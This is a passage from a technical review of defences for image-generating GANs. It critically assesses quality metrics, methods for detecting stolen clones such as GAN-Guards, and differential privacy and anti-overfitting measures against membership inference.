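The NIQE scores are not evidence that the six alterations preserved image quality. The average score stayed the same to two decimal places under all six, which would be very unlikely if the score were working. It may have failed because NIQE normally analyses patches of 96 by 96 pixels, and these images are only 64 by 64.

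The PIQE scores do change, but they are far better for the noisy images than for the originals. Adding random noise to a photograph doesn't improve it, so PIQE is not a sensible measure of these images' quality either. The only remaining evidence of quality is the visual examples, which look acceptable to Hu and Pang.

The paper also uses mismatched metrics for the two sides of the trade-off, with FID for the clones and NIQE and PIQE for the altered images. If faint noise raises the clone's FID, it should also raise the FID of the images that paying customers receive.

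### Recognising a stolen copy

An owner who can't prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened. Hu and Pang tested two existing methods in *Ownership Infringement Detection for Generative Adversarial Networks against Model Stealing* (2025) and found that neither detected a clone.

One defense is to watermark the generator by training it to produce a marked image whenever it receives a special latent code. This works if a thief takes the model file, but a clone learns only from ordinary samples, so nothing trains it to respond to the code.

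The other method puts an invisible fingerprint in every training image, so that the generator learns to reproduce it in its samples. A clone could in principle learn the fingerprint from those samples, but it was readable in too few of the clone's images. Fingerprinting also gave the original GAN a worse FID, 26.41 compared with 20.27 for an unmodified GAN.

Both methods also flagged a GAN that was not a copy but had been trained on the same data from a different random start. Hu and Pang count this as a false alarm because they want to establish who owns a model, not who owns a dataset. An owner whose main concern is the data might find the alert useful.

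GAN-Guards detects stolen copies without changing the target GAN. The owner makes a clone of the target and trains an independent GAN on similar data that the target never used. The owner then trains a classifier to tell images made by the target or its clone from images made by the independent GAN, using 100,000 images from the target, 100,000 from the clone and 200,000 from the independent GAN. To check a suspect model, the owner runs 1,000 of its images through the classifier and calls the model stolen if at least 90% are classified as coming from the target or its clone.

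In the main test, on an SNGAN trained on 20,000 faces, GAN-Guards correctly classified a direct copy, a clone and two independently trained models. It also recognised clones that used PGGAN or StyleGAN, although the owner's own clone was an SNGAN. When Hu and Pang made a clone of the clone, and so on for four generations, GAN-Guards still identified almost all the images as coming from a copy.

GAN-Guards was also tested against attempts to evade it. Choosing a worse checkpoint of the clone didn't evade detection, because at least 98% of its images still counted as stolen. Noise, blur and compression lowered that share, but not below the threshold, even when the images were almost unusable. But further training on a different set of faces defeated GAN-Guards, the watermark and the fingerprint. This is a serious gap, since further training is an ordinary thing to do with a stolen model.

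Hu and Pang report 100% accuracy, but they tested few suspect models. These included only two types of model from honest developers, both with the target's architecture, which isn't enough to establish how often the test would flag an honest developer. The owner also has to set aside suitable data for the independent GAN, and in these experiments that set was as large as the target's own training set.

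An ownership check works only if the thief shows the copy's images to someone. An attacker who clones a GAN just to run membership inference in private doesn't have to show them.

### Differential privacy and what a clone inherits

Hiding who was in the training data calls for a change in training itself. The main method is differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the result. Let A and B be two datasets that differ in one record, M the randomised training procedure, and S any set of models it might produce. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such A, B and S:

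P(M(A) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(B) ∈ S) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. To see what this means for membership inference, let S be all the models that would lead an attacker to call the record a member. If A contains the record and B doesn't, the inequality becomes:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

With ε = 1.5 and δ = 0.0001, an attacker with a false positive rate of 1% can find at most about 4.5% of members. With ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000, so the formula sets no useful limit at that false positive rate.

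The guarantee still holds whatever an attacker later does with the model, a property called post-processing. Let f be any procedure that doesn't use the training data again, such as drawing samples and training a clone on them. Then f(M(A)) is in a given set of results exactly when M(A) is in the set of models that f maps to those results. The inequality already covers that set of models, so it also holds for f(M(A)) with the same ε and δ. If f is random, the same argument applies to each of its possible random choices.

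A clone of a differentially private GAN has the same privacy guarantee as the GAN, no matter how many samples the attacker collects or what attack they then run on the clone. The guarantee also covers attacks that don't use a clone. Differential privacy does not stop the attacker from making an excellent copy.

The guarantee protects a single record, but one person may have contributed several. If a person supplied three fingerprint scans and ε is 1.5 for each, the effective ε for all three together is three times as large, or 4.5. The highest possible true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% then rises from about 4.5% to about 90%.

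### How private training works

Developers usually train privately with a method called DP-SGD. It computes a separate gradient for each record in a batch, shortens any gradient longer than a set length C and adds noise to the total:

update = (1/B) × [Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise]

Here gᵢ is the gradient for record i, and B is the number of records in the batch. Clipping limits the effect of any single record, and the noise hides the effect that remains. An accounting method adds up the privacy loss over all training steps.

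A GAN's generator never processes real records, so developers can apply DP-SGD to the discriminator alone. The post-processing property then extends the privacy guarantee to the generator. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) also describes PATE-GAN, which trains several discriminators, called teachers, on separate parts of the data. Another discriminator learns from the teachers' privately combined judgements and trains the generator. Each record influences only one teacher, which limits the record's effect.

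### What the tests found

Hayes and colleagues tested a version that adds noise inside the discriminator as it processes images. They trained DCGANs on photographs of the ten most frequently pictured people in LFW, with δ = 0.0001, and attacked each model's own discriminator. The attack did no better than guessing at ε = 1.5, but its top-n precision reached 85% at ε = 28.3. They consider ε values below 10 acceptable for privacy, but the images at those values were very poor.

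Chen and colleagues approached the trade-off from the other side. They applied DP-SGD to a PGGAN trained on CelebA faces and chose the most noise that still gave good-looking images. For 20,000 training faces, the AUC of their calibrated attack with generator access fell from 0.68 to 0.59, and with samples alone it fell from 0.54 to 0.53. With smaller training sets and no calibration, access to the generator gave these AUCs:

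| Training faces | Ordinary training | Private training |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 1,024 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2,048 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 4,096 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Private training gave the most protection at intermediate training-set sizes and almost none with 512 faces, where people needed it most. It also took about ten times as long as ordinary training and worsened FID. Chen and colleagues did not test the protection on the other GANs and datasets because private training always made their output unacceptably poor.

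The value of ε in these experiments was above 10¹⁰. At that value, e^ε has more than four billion digits, so the formal guarantee provides no useful protection. The AUCs did fall, but this shows only that this amount of clipping and noise weakened these particular attacks. A better attack might bring the AUCs back up. The post-processing property extends the formal guarantee to a clone, but it provides no useful protection there either.

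Later methods try to produce more useful data with the same amount of noise. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, describes one that adds noise to the gradient for the generated image, which contains fewer numbers than the gradient for the whole network. Another trains an autoencoder on public data and then trains a private GAN on the autoencoder's features. The guide reports that private GANs still generally show a pronounced trade-off between privacy and usefulness, and describes diffusion models as the state of the art for realistic images.

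Newer kinds of generator have the same problem. According to *Decomposing Private Image Generation via Coarse-to-Fine Wavelet Modeling* (2026), the clipping and noise needed for strong privacy can still overwhelm the training signal in large image generators, particularly for finely detailed images such as faces. Results look better for some simpler data. The 2025 survey cites DTGAN, a GAN for tables, where training the discriminator privately kept membership attacks close to the 50% expected from guessing.

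### Reducing overfitting without a guarantee

Owners who can't accept poor images can try to reduce overfitting by other means. Hayes and colleagues tested dropout, which switches off random connections during training, here with a probability of one half in every layer of the discriminator. They trained DCGANs on the 10 or the 500 most frequently pictured people in LFW and measured the discriminator attack's improvement over guessing:

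| Defence | 10 people | 500 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 52% |
| Weight normalisation | 88% | 46% |
| Dropout | 70% | 23% |

Weight normalisation, which separates the length of each weight vector from its direction, barely helped and often made training unstable. Dropout helped more, especially with 500 people, but slowed training considerably. Hayes and colleagues also suggest that owners run the attack as the model trains and stop training when the images look good but the attack still does badly.

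*Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* changes the generator's objective instead. An ordinary generator tries to push the discriminator's scores for its samples towards 1. In the paper's maximum-entropy GAN (MEGAN), the generator tries to make the discriminator as uncertain as possible, by maximising the average of:

H(D) = −D log D − (1 − D) log(1 − D)

Here D is the discriminator's score for a generated sample. H is highest when D is 1/2, so the ideal solution is the same as for an ordinary GAN. The argument for privacy is that a discriminator can overfit only if it makes very few errors, and uncertainty keeps its error rate up. The argument is suggestive, but the objective applies only to generated samples and doesn't directly limit the scores of training records.

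The paper's other proposal, MIMGAN, adds a third network that is trained to predict a training record from a generated sample, and it penalises the generator when that network succeeds. However, the training procedure pairs each sample with a randomly chosen record, so the two are unrelated, and an ideal third network would make predictions that don't depend on the sample. MIMGAN worked in the experiments, but the theory behind it doesn't explain why.

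The researchers trained each GAN on a tenth of a dataset, so random guessing would have a precision of 10%. They measured usefulness by training a classifier on the generated images and testing it on real ones. PrivGAN, one of the rivals, trains a separate GAN on each part of the data and discourages the generators from producing distinguishable images.

| Model | Attack, digits | Classifier, digits | Attack, clothing | Classifier, clothing |
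|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 59.20% | 96.88% | 44.52% | 81.04% |
| MEGAN | 12.08% | 94.16% | 12.24% | 77.24% |
| MIMGAN | 13.01% | 92.97% | 11.44% | 77.69% |
| PrivGAN | 12.18% | 77.51% | 12.96% | 67.07% |
| Differentially private GAN | 10.07% | 59.67% | 10.35% | 56.23% |

MEGAN and MIMGAN brought the attack close to random guessing with a small loss of usefulness. The comparison with the differentially private GAN is less fair than it looks. The paper gives that GAN's δ but not its ε, so its privacy guarantee may have been very strict. MEGAN and MIMGAN have no such guarantee.

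The researchers also estimated the total variation distance between the discriminator's scores for members and non-members. This distance is the most by which the true positive rate of any attack using only those scores can exceed its false positive rate. In a separate test on digits, MEGAN reduced it from 0.35 to 0.06. This reduction is better evidence than the failure of one attack, but a distance of 0.06 still allows an attacker with a false positive rate of 1% to find up to 7% of members. The result also concerns the discriminator, which most owners never release. The tests did not include attacks on the generator or its samples.

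Sun and colleagues propose finding the attributes that a GAN has overfitted, then editing its outputs or retraining it so that those attributes vary more. They conclude that this greatly reduces the risk, but they assumed that the correction would work perfectly and simulated it by leaving those attributes out of the attack. The attack's AUC then fell to almost 0.5 when the attacker had only samples, but stayed above 0.55 when the attacker had access to the generator. This shows which attributes the attack depends on, but does not show that an owner can correct them.

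The simplest defence is a larger training set, which weakens attacks on the generator and its samples without making the images worse. Chen and colleagues warn that membership is highly likely to leak from GANs trained on fewer than 10,000 records, and many medical datasets are smaller than that. An attack can also succeed by recognising a person, so an owner who can collect more data should add new people rather than more records of the same ones.
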